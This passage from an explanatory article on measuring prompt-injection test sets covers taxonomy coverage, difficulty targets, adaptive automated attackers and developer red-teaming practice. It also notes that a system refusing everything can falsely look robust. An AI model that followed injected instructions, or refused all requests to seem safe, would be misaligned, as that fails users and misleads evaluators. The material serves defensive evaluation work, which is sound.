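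From these results, the red team could claim that, for English instructions in a single email, the set tests four of eight listed techniques with at least 100 attacks each, tests two more with fewer, and omits split instructions and threats. It could not claim that the set covers prompt injection. A reader would need the attacks, their labels and the embeddings to check the figures. Publishing working attacks may help attackers, so a developer could instead publish the tables and give an independent auditor access to the rest.

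### What textbooks and developers ask for

Some of this information, including the rules for scoring a response, also belongs in the test specification that the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter recommends. The specification sets difficulty targets, which the invented report should have included. If every system resists an attack easily, the attack adds to taxonomy coverage but can't distinguish a strong system from a weak one. The chapter recommends including harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would otherwise look robust.

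Damianakis and Psounis quote a warning from a recent Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model) that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security", since a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. A high score for taxonomy coverage or ball coverage on a fixed set doesn't address this concern. Testing with an adaptive attacker can address it better, provided that the developer states how many attempts the attacker had.

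Developers also try to make their automated attackers produce more varied attacks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its red-teaming system for finding different manipulation techniques instead of new wordings, and OpenAI requires its system not to settle on a single style of attack. Neither practice gives readers a reference space or a coverage figure, though both are sensible ways to direct an attacker. Damianakis and Psounis add that some developers judge diversity by inspection or draw on unpublished lists of strategies.

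Developers still use fixed test sets alongside adaptive attackers. Anthropic and Google both report results on attacks reused from a public prompt-injection competition. Using the same attacks makes results easier to compare between models and over time, while an adaptive attacker can look for weaknesses that the fixed set doesn't test. A developer who uses both should report their coverage separately, because pooling them would combine a curated sample with one whose sampling strategy kept changing.
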